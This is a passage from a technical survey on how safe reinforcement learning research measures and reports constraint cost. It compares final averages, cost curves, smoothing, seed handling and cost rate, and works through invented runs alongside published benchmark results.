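| Ji and colleagues | Mean cost over ten evaluation rounds, divided by the limit | How often cost was near, far above or far below the limit |
| Gronauer | Mean cost over four seeds at the best settings, divided by the limit | Cost curves, but no score |
| Zhao and colleagues | Final cost, divided by TRPO's in summaries | Cost rate, and curves in an appendix |
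| Belouadah and colleagues | Interquartile mean over the last 100 epochs, with five seeds | Frequency of violations after the first 30% of training, and speed of recovery |
| Tomilin and colleagues | Mean cost of the last policy over 128 test episodes, with ten seeds | Cost above the limit, in an appendix |

Other recent papers vary just as much. *SB-TRPO* (2025) includes training curves in its supplementary material, with each point averaged over the past 20 epochs. *TraCeS* (2025) notes that its curves plot cost in the training environment while its tables report separate evaluations, so the end of a curve may not match the table. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* goes further than most by defining its average cost over all training episodes, along with the share of episodes that broke the limit and the average size of the excess.

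The field does pay attention to what happens during training, but the number in the main table, which other researchers are most likely to copy, commonly covers only the end of training.

### How far the defence holds

Ease of comparison is one reason to prefer final averages, but it applies mostly within one benchmark, where the same people ran every algorithm with the same code and evaluation, and much less between papers. Ji and colleagues compared several implementations of the same algorithms on PointGoal1 with the same limit. PPO-Lagrangian's final cost was 1.50 times the limit in their own library and 0.77 times in the older code released with Safety Gym, so it met the limit only in the older code. CPO's cost ranged from 1.10 to 2.05 times the limit across three implementations.

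The averaging window and the rule for choosing actions also vary. An average over the last 100 epochs covers many policies, while an average over 128 test episodes covers only one. Gronauer gradually reduced the exploration noise during training and switched it off for evaluation. Ray and colleagues had found that CPO failed to meet the limit, and Gronauer credits the gradual reduction with helping it do so. A developer who leaves some noise in the deployed policy can't assume that Gronauer's final costs will apply.

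A better argument for the final average is its relevance to deployment. If the policy stays fixed and meets the same conditions in use as in testing, no measure of training can replace a direct estimate of its expected cost. But that estimate needs enough test episodes, and it must be for the policy that will be deployed, not a mean over seeds. Reporting the cost of the worst tenth of episodes and the number of seeds within the limit would add two columns to the results table and require no further training.

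The remaining defence, discussed in the previous section, is that unsafe events in a simulator do no real harm. Gronauer relies on it, but none of the five algorithms he tested got through training without violations, and he concludes that methods of this type may be unsuitable for learning on real robots. Tomilin and colleagues also found methods that exceeded the limit earlier in training but finished within it. A low final average is therefore no evidence that an algorithm would be safe to train outside the simulator.

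## How to plot cost against training steps

A cost curve can show what happened before the period covered by the final average, but only if the researcher logs all the costs and doesn't average out the violations when plotting them. Ray and colleagues describe two ways earlier researchers compared safety during training. Some, including Achiam and colleagues, looked at the curves and preferred algorithms with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others counted how many times the agent entered an unsafe state over the whole run. A figure that plots both the cost of each epoch and a running total allows both comparisons.

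### What to log

The log should have a row for every step, with the seed, step number, episode and cost. This takes little space, since the ten million costs in a PointGoal1 run are all 0 or 1 and fit into ten megabytes at one byte each. A log of epoch averages is smaller, but it doesn't show whether an average of 20 came from every episode having a cost of about 20 or from one in ten having a cost of 200 and the rest having none.

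A step-level log also keeps costs that episode totals can miss. A batch may end partway through an episode, and some software averages only the episodes that finished. If the software then abandons the unfinished episode, the episodic cost never includes any collisions that occurred in it.

The horizontal axis should count environment steps, because an epoch has no standard length. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps for the Point and Car robots and 60,000 for Doggo, while *SB-TRPO* used 20,000, so epoch 50 falls between one million and three million steps. When software runs many copies of an environment at once, the step count and the total cost should include every copy. *SB-TRPO* used 20 copies, so the count should rise by 20 each time they all advance one step.

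The training-step axis should start at the agent's first action, even if learning starts later. Some algorithms first take random actions to collect data, and this warm-up belongs on the plot if a safety measure should cover all of the agent's experience, as Ray and colleagues recommend. A few hundred random steps hardly matter in a run of a million, but a long warm-up may be the most dangerous part of training because the agent has learned nothing yet.

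Sometimes part of the system was trained beforehand. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) taught simulated legged robots to walk while a recovery controller took over whenever the robot strayed too far from an upright posture. They had already trained this controller, also with reinforcement learning, and their main results assume it exists from the start. That is reasonable if a developer has such a controller. If it would have to learn on the same robot, the plot should also include the robot's falls during that training, to the left of the point where the main policy starts.

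### Four panels on one axis

The pseudocode below logs a run and draws it. It assumes one copy of the environment and episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

```
for each seed:
    step = 0; total_cost = 0
    start an episode: ep_return = ep_cost = ep_length = 0
    while step < training_budget:
        if step < warmup: action = random action
        else:             action = sample from current policy
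        reward, cost, done = environment(action)
        step += 1; total_cost += cost
        ep_return += reward; ep_cost += cost; ep_length += 1
        save step row: seed, step, cost, total_cost
        if done:
            save episode row: seed, step, ep_return, ep_cost, ep_length
            start a new episode
        if an update is due: update the policy

draw four panels, stacked, with step on the shared horizontal axis:
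    1. return            mean per epoch, one thin line per seed
    2. episodic cost     the same, plus a dashed line at the limit
    3. cumulative cost   total_cost, plus a dashed line of slope limit/1000
    4. episode length    mean per epoch, one thin line per seed
```

The step count and the total cost never reset within a run. In the episodic cost panel, drawing each episode as a faint dot behind the line also helps. A policy that incurs a cost of 200 in every tenth episode then produces a row of dots far above the limit, even if its epoch average stays below it.

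The figure includes a return panel because an agent can keep its cost low by doing very little. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* gives an example from FormulaOne, a task in which a simulated race car has to drive through seven stages of a track. Across 1,000 test episodes, no policy completed a single stage, and the policies with lower costs had mostly just driven less far, which a cost curve alone would not show.

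This panel should show the reward from the task itself, without any bonus that the training method adds. The method in that study uses a vision–language model (a network trained on images and text) to compare camera images with descriptions of safe driving, and adds a bonus to PPO-Lagrangian's reward when they match. On a simpler task, where a car has to reach a goal, the logged return after two million steps was 23.7 with the bonus and 0.9 for ordinary PPO-Lagrangian. But the bonus could contribute up to about 31 per episode, so we can't tell from the gap which car was better at reaching the goal.

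Episode length matters when an episode can end early. In Hopper, an episode ends when the simulated one-legged robot falls over, which leaves it less time to incur cost. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 on every fourth step. If it falls after 80 steps, its episodic cost is 20, which is within the limit. If it stays upright for 1,000 steps, its episodic cost is 250. As the robot learned to balance, the episodic cost panel would make it look less safe, while the length panel would show that its episodes were getting longer.

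The cumulative panel shows the number of unsafe steps so far. Its slope is the current cost per step, so the curve is steeper when unsafe steps are more frequent. With 1,000-step episodes, an agent that stays exactly at the cost limit of 25 per episode follows a straight line with a slope of 0.025. If episodes vary in length, this line is only a guide.

### Runs A to D

The four invented runs from the previous section have 10,000 steps per epoch, so each lasts a million steps. In the episodic cost panel, their curves all finish at 20 but have different shapes. Run A is flat, run B drops once, after 200,000 steps, and run C zigzags until step 900,000. Run D drops at step 450,000 and rises again at step 900,000.

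The cumulative panel shows how many unsafe steps these patterns add up to:

| Steps taken | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D | Line at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| 450,000 | 9,000 | 45,000 | 9,200 | 18,000 | 11,250 |
| 900,000 | 18,000 | 54,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 22,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 56,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |

Run B's line rises steeply and then runs parallel to run A's, 36,000 unsafe steps higher. Run C's line rises in jumps but stays so close to run A's that the two would be hard to tell apart at normal print size. Run D's line rises twice as fast as run A's, then goes flat, and does not drop below the dashed line until about step 720,000. Run C is therefore easiest to recognise from its episodic cost, and the extra harm in run B is easiest to see in its total. The length panel is flat at 1,000 for all four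 runs.

### The exploring agent or the tested policy

A curve labeled "cost" can show either experienced cost or evaluation cost. Experienced cost is the cost the agent incurs while learning, with its exploration noise on. Evaluation cost comes from separate test episodes, for which the researcher freezes the policy and usually turns the noise off. Many training programs pause periodically to run these tests, and a plot of the results against training steps looks just like a plot of experienced cost.

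The noise usually comes from random sampling. For each action, such as how far to turn the steering wheel, the network outputs a mean and a spread. During training, the software draws a random value from that distribution, so the car sometimes steers a little more or less than the mean. In a deterministic test, the software always uses the mean. A car that has learned to pass close to a hazard may therefore stay clear of it in the test but clip it repeatedly in training. A car can also do worse in the test, because if its mean action keeps it pressed against a barrier, it might get free only through random variation.

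*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* measured both costs for the same training runs. In the goal-reaching task above, the car had to avoid eight puddles and a moving box, with a cost limit of 25. After two million steps, the mean training cost over three seeds was 25.6 (standard deviation 6.8) with the image-based bonus and 43.0 (standard deviation 4.5) without it, so the two methods look clearly different.

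The researchers then ran 200 deterministic test episodes for each policy and counted "catastrophes", meaning episodes with a cost of more than 100. The catastrophe rate was 11.3% with the bonus and 12.5% without it. When they pooled these runs with another set that had trained for one million steps, the 95% interval for the difference ran from 3.1 percentage points lower with the bonus to 1.9 points higher. They therefore detected no difference, though a small one could still exist.

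Part of this contrast could come from comparing a mean with a rate of very bad episodes. But the gap in mean cost also shrank, from about 17 in training to about 2 in testing. The per-run test results average 32.3 with the bonus and 34.2 without it.

The same study compared the two methods on MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with traffic at three levels of difficulty. Here the disagreement between training and testing went further:

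| Task | Training cost, without / with bonus | Test cost, without / with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal (two million steps) | 43.0 / 25.6 | 34.2 / 32.3 |
| MetaDrive, easy | 30.2 / 52.2 | 81.0 / 194.7 |
| MetaDrive, medium | 39.7 / 33.0 | 176.4 / 129.9 |
| MetaDrive, hard | 40.9 / 43.8 | 149.8 / 105.1 |

On the hard level, the method with the bonus had a slightly higher training cost but a much lower test cost. All the MetaDrive policies had more than twice the cost in testing as in training, so turning off the noise doesn't guarantee a safer result. Turning it off may not be the only cause of the gap, because the traffic was random in training and fixed in testing, and the training figure is an average over the last 100 episodes, some of them from slightly older policies. The study didn't run the same frozen policies with and without noise on these tasks, so it doesn't show how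 much of the gap comes from the noise alone.

Experienced cost is the right curve for judging the safety of people near the robot while it learns, and evaluation cost is closer to what a customer using the frozen policy will face. When both are available, they can share a panel, with a solid line for experienced cost and separate markers for evaluation cost. Any collisions during tests on the physical robot should also count toward the total.

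Measures with "training" in their name do not always use experienced cost. Tomilin and colleagues report how far each algorithm went over the limit during training, but they calculate this from the evaluated cost of the policy at successive points in the run. The result tracks how the policy improved, but it can miss violations caused only by exploration.

The distinction between training and test costs matters more with a recovery controller, because the policy doesn't choose every action. Daneshmand and colleagues counted every fall throughout training, with the controller active. Their method had 255 times fewer falls than ordinary PPO on one simulated robot, 43 times fewer on another and 21 times fewer on a third. In a separate test, they froze the final policy and switched the controller off. If they had plotted the test falls as the training curve, it would have included falls that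 the controller prevented during training. A log for such a system should record whether the policy or the recovery controller chose each action.

### What smoothing removes

Raw cost curves are jagged, so researchers often smooth them with a moving average, which replaces each point with the mean of the last several epochs. Smoothing makes slow trends easier to see, but it can hide a short violation by averaging it with neighboring epochs.

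Run C is the extreme case. A 20-epoch window always contains about as many epochs at 40 as at 0, so once the window is full, the smoothed line stays between 19 and 20. It is practically the same as the line for run A, which never broke the limit, even though run C broke it in 45 of its 100 epochs.

A single bad epoch suffers in a different way. Suppose the cost is 20 throughout, except for one epoch at 300. The 20-epoch average peaks at

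$$\frac{300 + 19 \times 20}{20} = 34.$$

Smoothing makes a violation of 275 look like a violation of 9. The violation also seems to last for 20 epochs, because the bad epoch stays in the window that long. If the cost in every other epoch is still 20, a one-epoch cost of up to 120 would not push the smoothed line above the limit, so a reader would see no violation.

Smoothing can also make a violation look longer than it was. Run B comes within the limit of 25 at epoch 21, but its moving average still includes the early epochs, when cost was 200, and doesn't drop below 25 until epoch 40. The smoothed curve therefore shows a violation of 39 epochs, almost twice the true length.

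Published work does use windows of this size. The training curves in *SB-TRPO* average over 20 epochs. Some smoothing also happens before plotting. *SB-TRPO* reports costs averaged over the past 50 training episodes, which cover two and a half epochs if each episode lasts 1,000 steps. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* uses OmniSafe's average of the last 100 completed episodes, which cover five epochs on the FormulaOne task. A researcher who plots these averages without further smoothing may think the curve shows raw costs.

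The length of the averaging window can change whether a method seems to meet the cost limit, which is a good reason to state it in the caption. In one comparison on FormulaOne, with a limit of 25 and only two seeds, PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 20.9 at the final epoch and 41.4 over the last ten epochs.

It is better to plot the raw epoch values as a thin line, with a smoothed line over it if the trend is hard to see. Violation measures, such as the highest cost or the number of epochs above the limit, should use the raw values. A single epoch just above the limit may still be due to chance, and the dots for individual episodes help readers judge whether it is.

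### Several seeds on one plot

Averaging over seeds can hide a violation just as averaging over time can. Suppose two seeds of run C start at 40 and 0, and whenever one rises, the other falls, so their mean is exactly 20 at every epoch. For the first 90 epochs, one or the other is always 15 above the limit, but a reader who sees only the mean would conclude that both were safe.

Real seeds will rarely oppose each other so neatly, but the mean still tends to flatten as a researcher averages more of them. The simplest remedy is to draw each seed as a separate thin line. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* does this in its FormulaOne figure, with faint lines for the seeds, a bold line for their mean and a dashed line at the limit.

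Plotting a separate line for each seed also helps when runs stop early. Several runs in that study ended before their planned 50 epochs, and the researchers cut each averaged curve where its shortest run stopped. One method's curve therefore ends at epoch 25, although two of its three seeds ran to epoch 50, so the plot may leave out later violations in those two runs. With separate lines, the short run could end with a marker while the other two continued.

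When there are too many seeds to draw separately, it is useful to plot the highest cost over the seeds at each epoch along with the mean. For the two opposed runs, this maximum would be a flat line at 40. However, the maximum tends to rise as a study adds seeds, so a study can look less safe only because it ran more of them. If every seed broke the limit in a random 5% of its epochs, the maximum over five seeds would be above the limit in about 23% of epochs, and the maximum over 20 seeds in about 64%.

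A high quantile, such as the cost that 90% of seeds stay below, does not grow in this way and suits a study with 20 seeds or more. With five seeds it is essentially a blend of the two highest values, so the maximum is clearer. Neither line follows a single run, since the worst seed at one epoch may be the best at the next. A maximum that stays at 40 could mean that one policy is always unsafe or that different policies are unsafe at different epochs, and only the separate lines for each seed can show which.

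### Shaded bands and the number of seeds

Most published curves have a shaded band around the mean, which can represent at least three different quantities. The standard deviation measures how much the runs differ from each other. A 95% confidence interval shows how precisely the study has estimated the mean. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true mean. The range runs from the lowest result among the seeds to the highest.

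The mean cost can be far from the cost of most seeds. The five seeds from the previous section have costs of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 80, which gives a mean of 20. The table also includes a larger study with the same proportions and the same mean, in which sixteen seeds cost 5 and four cost 80.

| Band | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean plus or minus one standard deviation | −14 to 54 | −11 to 51 |
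| 95% confidence interval for the mean | −22 to 62 | 6 to 34 |
| Range | 5 to 80 | 5 to 80 |

The confidence intervals are $\bar{x} \pm t\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the mean, $s$ is the standard deviation, $n$ is the number of seeds, and $t$ is 2.78 for five seeds and 2.09 for twenty. They are only approximate for data this skewed. In general, adding seeds narrows the confidence interval but does not make the runs more alike. In the larger study, the interval's upper limit is 34, but a fifth of the policies have a cost of 80. A developer who mistook the interval for the spread of outcomes would think such a policy almost impossible.

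Several of these bands also extend below zero, even though cost can't be negative. *SB-TRPO* reports a cost of 22 for PPO-Lagrangian on one task, with a standard deviation of 37, so a symmetric band would run from −15 to 59. Cutting the band off at zero removes the negative values, but the upper edge is still misleading when one or two seeds account for most of the cost.

Captions do not always make clear what a band shows. *SB-TRPO* describes its standard deviations as variability across five seeds, but its entry for CPO on the same task has a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 6.63. Five costs with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 2.2, since none of them can be negative. The reported value must therefore include some other variation, perhaps between episodes or epochs. The formula for the standard deviation can also differ between papers. *Vision–Language Signals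 in Constrained RL* divides by the number of seeds, while Daneshmand and colleagues divide by one less than that number. With three seeds, the first formula gives a standard deviation about 18% smaller.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* traces concern about results from a handful of runs to a 2018 paper by Henderson and colleagues and to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a 2021 paper by Agarwal and colleagues. Daneshmand and colleagues cite the 2021 paper for their plots, which show the interquartile mean with a 95% bootstrap interval. To make a bootstrap interval, the software draws a new set of seeds at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. It does this many times and keeps the middle 95% of the results. The interval can't go below zero when all the costs are positive, which is an improvement, but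 the interquartile mean still leaves out the seeds with the highest costs. The bootstrap also only resamples existing results, so three similar seeds will produce a narrow interval even if the next ten vary widely.

In the seed study from the previous section, Tomilin and colleagues also plotted the training curves with three seeds and with 20. With three, the bands of the different algorithms overlapped for most of training, so a reader could not tell which algorithm was ahead. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, where the first three runs happened to give similar results, a reader could not have told from the three-seed plot that the interval was too narrow.

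The number of seeds needed varies a lot between tasks. With ten seeds, the 95% interval was about ±5% of the mean on Point Goal and Point Circle, but about ±30% on Point Push and two walking tasks. With only two seeds, it was ±382% on one of the walking tasks, in which a six-legged robot has to keep certain feet off the ground. These percentages average reward and cost together, so they don't show how many seeds a cost curve needs by itself. Cost could well need more, because a few unsafe runs can dominate its mean.

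Two runs with the same seed can also differ. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* trained one method twice on FormulaOne with the same five seeds and the same settings. For one seed, the average cost over the last ten epochs was 32.6 the first time, above the limit, and 12.1 the second time, well below it. Rerunning a published seed may therefore not reproduce its cost curve, even with identical code.

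In a fast simulator, running more seeds takes only computing time. Tomilin and colleagues could train PPO on Reacher Reach for 500 million steps in 13 minutes. On a physical robot, every extra seed repeats the dangerous early part of training, so a study may be limited to two or three. With so few seeds, a shaded band adds very little, and the best plot is a labelled line for each seed with the limit drawn across them.

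## Cost rate: the average cost over the whole of training

The cost rate is the total cost of a training run divided by the number of environment steps. Ray and colleagues recommended it in 2019 as a single number for safety during training, to be reported alongside the return and the cost of the final policy. They compute it from experienced cost, so it includes every hazard the robot enters while exploring.

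### From a rate to a test

Suppose a run has $M$ episodes with an average length of $T_{\text{ep}}$ steps, and let $C_m$ be the total cost of episode $m$. The run then has $M\,T_{\text{ep}}$ steps, and its cost rate is

$$\rho_c = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} C_m}{M\,T_{\text{ep}}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho_c\,T_{\text{ep}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} C_m.$$

The right-hand side of the second equation is the average episodic cost over all of training. The average training episode therefore meets the limit when

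$$\rho_c\,T_{\text{ep}} \le d.$$

With a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the cost rate must be at most 0.025, or one unsafe step in 40. Ray and colleagues draw this value as a dashed line across their cost-rate plots.

The line stays in one place only if episodes have a fixed length. If a walking robot kept falling and its episodes averaged 400 steps, the same limit of 25 would allow a cost rate of 0.0625.

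### The case for counting every unsafe step

Ray and colleagues considered two alternatives to the cost rate, total cost and the sum of costs above the limit, and called their choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial". Their first argument is that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened. That is true when two runs have the same number of steps, but total cost would then rank them the same way.

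The cost rate is more useful than the total cost only when runs differ in length. Suppose two laboratories run the same algorithm at a steady cost of 20 per episode, one for 1 million steps and the other for 1.2 million. Their totals are 20,000 and 24,000, although the agents behaved identically, while the cost rate is 0.020 per step in both runs.

Ray and colleagues argue against measures that add up only the cost above the limit, because equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk. A robot that spends 20 steps of each episode in hazards takes twice the risk of one that spends 10, even though both are within a limit of 25.

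This argument is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same paper, where Ray and colleagues explain why they prefer constraints to a general trade-off between objectives. They write that a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The limit is supposed to mark that point. If it does, the difference between 20 and 10 matters little, yet the cost rate still counts it as an improvement.

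Whether to count all of the cost or only the part above a limit depends on what the cost represents. If every step in a hazard has the same small chance of injuring someone, all of those steps should count. If the cost is heat that a motor can shed up to a certain level, only the heat above that level does damage.

### Runs A to D

The table gives the cost rate for the four invented runs and for a longer version of run B that continues at a cost of 20 until epoch 1,000.

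| Run | Unsafe steps | Episodes above the limit | Cost rate | Average episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 0 | 0.020 | 20, passes |
| B | 56,000 | 200 | 0.056 | 56, fails |
| C | 20,000 | 450 | 0.020 | 20, passes |
| D | 20,000 | 450 | 0.020 | 20, passes |
| B, 1,000 epochs | 236,000 | 200 | 0.0236 | 23.6, passes |

All four original runs had a final average of 20, but run B's cost rate was almost three times the others' because of its early burst. Runs C and D had the same cost rate as run A, although each broke the limit in 450 of its 1,000 episodes, because their low-cost episodes offset their high-cost ones.

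Extending run B doesn't change the 40,000 steps the robot spends in hazards during the first 20 epochs, and it more than quadruples the total cost. But the cost rate falls by more than half and is within the limit from epoch 720 onwards. A researcher could therefore improve a poor cost rate just by leaving a safe policy running.

Ray and colleagues conceded that a much longer run could "average away" bad behaviour early in training, and that a run with large swings in cost could have the same rate as a steady one, even though the steady one is clearly better. They still thought the cost rate was a good measure on balance.

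Plotting the rate as it develops, as they did, shows some of what the last value leaves out. Run D's running rate stays at 0.040 until step 450,000, so the curve clearly shows its long violation. Run C's violation is much harder to see. Its running rate is 0.040 after one epoch, 0.020 after two and 0.027 after three, and from the fourth epoch on it never exceeds 0.025.

### When one run dominates another

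Ray and colleagues also proposed a rule for ranking agents. Any agent whose final policy breaks the limit ranks below any agent whose final policy meets it. If agents $A_1$ and $A_2$ both meet it and have trained for the same number of steps, $A_1$ dominates $A_2$ when

$$J_r(A_1) \ge J_r(A_2) \quad \text{and} \quad \rho_c(A_1) \le \rho_c(A_2),$$

with at least one of the two inequalities strict. In other words, $A_1$ has to be better on final return or cost rate and no worse on the other.

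If runs A to D all finished with the same return, A, C and D would each dominate B, and none of those three would dominate another. If B finished with a slightly higher return than A, neither would dominate the other. The rule doesn't set an exchange rate between reward and unsafe steps, which seems sensible because that rate would differ between applications.

Requiring all runs to have the same number of training steps also prevents researchers from improving a method's cost rate by running a safe policy for longer. But it removes the main reason for dividing by the number of steps, because total cost would rank the runs in the same order.

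The absolute priority of the final policy is more doubtful. A run with a cost of 10 for 90 epochs and 26 for the last ten would have a cost rate of 0.0116, about a fifth of run B's, but it would rank below B because it finishes one unit above the limit. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. Ray and colleagues relax the condition when they compare algorithms, asking only that the average violation be zero or "within noise of zero", but they don't say how much noise to allow.

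### The 2019 benchmark

The first large set of cost rates came from Ray and colleagues' benchmark of 18 environments, with three seeds for each. They divided each result by PPO's before averaging. For the final violation, they first subtracted the limit from the cost and counted any negative result as zero, so a safe run could not offset an unsafe one in the average.

| Algorithm | Final return | Final violation | Cost rate |
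|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

A cost rate of 0.245 means that PPO-Lagrangian incurred about a quarter of PPO's cost over training, averaged across environments. All the algorithms trained for the same number of steps in each environment, so dividing total costs instead of cost rates would have given the same values.

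The normalised figures can't be compared with the 0.025 threshold. If PPO's rate in some environment were 0.06, a quarter of it would be 0.015, well under the threshold, but if PPO's rate were 0.20, a quarter would be 0.05, twice the threshold. Readers have to look at the unnormalised curves to find out whether an algorithm's average training episode was safe.

The final violation and the cost rate can rank two algorithms differently. On Doggo, CPO finished slightly further above the limit than PPO, with a violation of 1.065, but its cost rate was 0.878, so it incurred about 12% less cost over training. It also earned about half of PPO's return, and a robot that is slower to learn to walk may reach fewer hazards.

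The two Lagrangian methods swap places too. TRPO-Lagrangian had the smaller final violation and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate. By the dominance rule neither beats the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian also earned more return. It is tempting to conclude that one method learns more safely and the other ends up safer, but the results for each robot don't support this:

| Robot | Final return, PPO-Lag. / TRPO-Lag. | Final violation | Cost rate |
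|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.348 / 0.565 | 0.054 / 0.014 | 0.278 / 0.274 |
| Car | 0.373 / 0.374 | 0.004 / 0.022 | 0.238 / 0.244 |
| Doggo | 0.0 / 0.054 | 0.021 / 0.019 | 0.218 / 0.277 |

TRPO-Lagrangian did better on both safety measures with the Point robot, and PPO-Lagrangian did better on both with Car. The ranking differs between the two measures only on Doggo, which also accounts for nearly all of the overall gap in cost rate. PPO-Lagrangian earned no return on Doggo, so its low cost rate there may be due more to the robot never learning the task than to careful learning.

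The gap in final violation is even less reliable, because one bad run could account for it. Each algorithm's average covers 54 runs, so a difference of 0.008 adds up to about 0.43 over all of them. If PPO finished at a cost of 65 in some environment, a single PPO-Lagrangian run that finished there at 42 instead of within the limit would produce that difference. Ray and colleagues give no measure of spread between seeds in these tables, and with three seeds per environment the swap is too weak to count as a finding.

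The difference between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is much more reliable. On all three robots, CPO's cost rate was at least 1.8 times that of either Lagrangian method, and its final violation was many times larger. However, these results are for the implementations that Ray and colleagues tested in 2019.

### A lower rate from a stricter start

The clearest later example of two methods with similar final costs and different cost rates comes from Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*. They started from the Lagrangian method with a damped multiplier that Stooke and colleagues had introduced, and made two changes. The agent observes how much of its cost allowance remains in the current episode, and the limit starts at 10 and rises to 25 in steps of five. They call the method Simmer. With five seeds per task, the results at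 the end of training were:

| Task | Final cost, Simmer / original | Cost rate, Simmer / original |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 24.64 / 25.55 | 0.0177 / 0.0251 |
| PointButton1 | 24.37 / 23.98 | 0.0183 / 0.0256 |
| PointPush1 | 25.93 / 23.55 | 0.0177 / 0.0228 |
| CarGoal1 | 25.31 / 22.68 | 0.0178 / 0.0255 |
| CarButton1 | 25.95 / 24.98 | 0.0181 / 0.0255 |
| CarPush1 | 17.60 / 19.41 | 0.0144 / 0.0201 |

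Simmer's cost rate was between 22% and 30% lower on all six tasks, although its final cost was higher on four of them. A table of final costs alone would give no reason to prefer Simmer.

Much of this reduction probably follows from the schedule. If the limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25 each applied for a quarter of training, an agent that matched its limit exactly would average 17.5 per episode, a rate of 0.0175. Simmer's rate was between 0.0177 and 0.0183 on five tasks. Its agent spent fewer steps in hazards, which is an improvement if every unsafe step matters. But the lower rate doesn't show that Simmer violated the limit of 25 less often, because the original method could have reached a rate of about 0.025 by staying close to 25 throughout.

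The stricter start also has drawbacks. Sootla and colleagues say that Simmer needs more training data, because it in effect learns a series of safe policies, and that it still has a burst of violations at the beginning. On CarGoal1, its final return was 23.97, compared with 27.46 for the original.

These results also show that the dominance rule can be sensitive to small differences in final cost. Applied strictly, it puts Simmer ahead of the original on PointGoal1, where only Simmer finished below the limit of 25, and behind on CarGoal1, where only the original did. Simmer exceeded the limit on CarGoal1 by 0.31, far less than the standard deviation of its final cost, which was 2.67.

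### The same formula under other names

*State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the formula for cost rate but calls it "cost regret". The name can mislead, because regret in learning theory usually measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible policy, and this formula includes no such comparison. The paper also describes the measure as the total of all violations in training, although the formula divides that total by the number of steps.

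Their agent takes only camera images as input. It learns a compact model of its surroundings and a function that separates safe situations from unsafe ones, then trains mostly inside the model. On six Safety Gym tasks, it had lower cost regret than two other model-based methods on all but PointGoal2.

The cost rate is an average per step, so it doesn't show one of the main attractions of sample-efficient methods, which is that they take fewer unsafe steps in total because they train for less time. Zhan and colleagues trained their method for a million steps on most tasks, and CPO and the Lagrangian methods for ten million. At a cost rate of 0.020, the shorter run would include 20,000 unsafe steps and the longer one 200,000. They report cost regret as a fraction of PPO's but don't state how long PPO trained. If PPO also ran for ten million steps, the fraction compares an early stretch of learning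 with a much longer one.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) keep the original name in *SafeDreamer*, another method that learns a model of its environment. They compute cost rate from training data, and return and episodic cost from ten separate test episodes. For most methods they set a much stricter cost limit of 2 per episode, which corresponds to a rate of 0.002 per step in a 1,000-step episode.

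However, the ranking rule in Huang and colleagues' appendix no longer uses the cost rate. Among agents that meet the limit, the one with the higher return ranks higher, and the speed at which episodic cost settles matters only if their returns are similar. An agent with a slightly better return could therefore rank higher after a far more dangerous training run, whereas the 2019 rule would have ranked neither agent above the other.

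The cost rate was still in use in 2026, at least in equivalent forms. The average training cost in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* is the cost rate multiplied by the episode length. Coursey and colleagues report the total cost per task, which would rank methods in the same order as the cost rate because their tasks are equally long.

### Counting violations instead

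The total number of violations, unlike the cost rate, measures how much harm it took to obtain the policy. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) made it their main criterion in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They trained four simulated walking and running robots and ended an episode as soon as the robot fell or, in one task, touched the ground with its head. Their agent learns a model of how the robot moves, uses it to predict up to ten steps ahead, and heavily penalizes predicted failures.

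Thomas and colleagues' main figure plots return against the total number of violations so far, so a curve that climbs steeply near the left edge belongs to an agent that learned the task with few violations. Their method reached returns similar to or better than those of the model-free safe methods, with a fraction of the violations. A version without the safety penalty learned competitively per step but had more violations, which an ordinary plot of return against steps would not show.

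This kind of plot does not show how long training took. A method that needed ten times as many steps could still have the better curve, which is acceptable if the priority is limiting violations but not if it is limiting robot time. The plot also would not reliably distinguish runs A, C and D, which all end with a total cost of 20,000. Run D's curve would have a vertical section where it stopped incurring cost, but only if its return changed during that period.

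When a violation ends the episode, the total cost is the number of failed episodes, and the cost per episode can be a poor guide to progress. Suppose a robot falls every 100 steps at first and every 500 later, and every episode ends in a fall. Its episodic cost stays at 1 even though its cost rate drops from 0.01 to 0.002.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, plot total violations against steps, below separate panels for return and for violations per test episode. They too treat the total as the main criterion. Their method, which replaces any action it predicts to be unsafe with one from a backup policy, had the lowest total on all four tasks, with five seeds each. Some curves start above zero because they counted violations from the random warm-up.

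Violations are not counted the same way in every panel, though, because training episodes end at the first violation and test episodes continue. A robot that stays in a hazard for 20 steps adds 1 to the training total and 20 to the test count, so the two can't be compared directly. The same problem arises between papers, where a total of 500 could mean 500 falls in one study and 25 slow drives across a hazard, at 20 steps each, in another.

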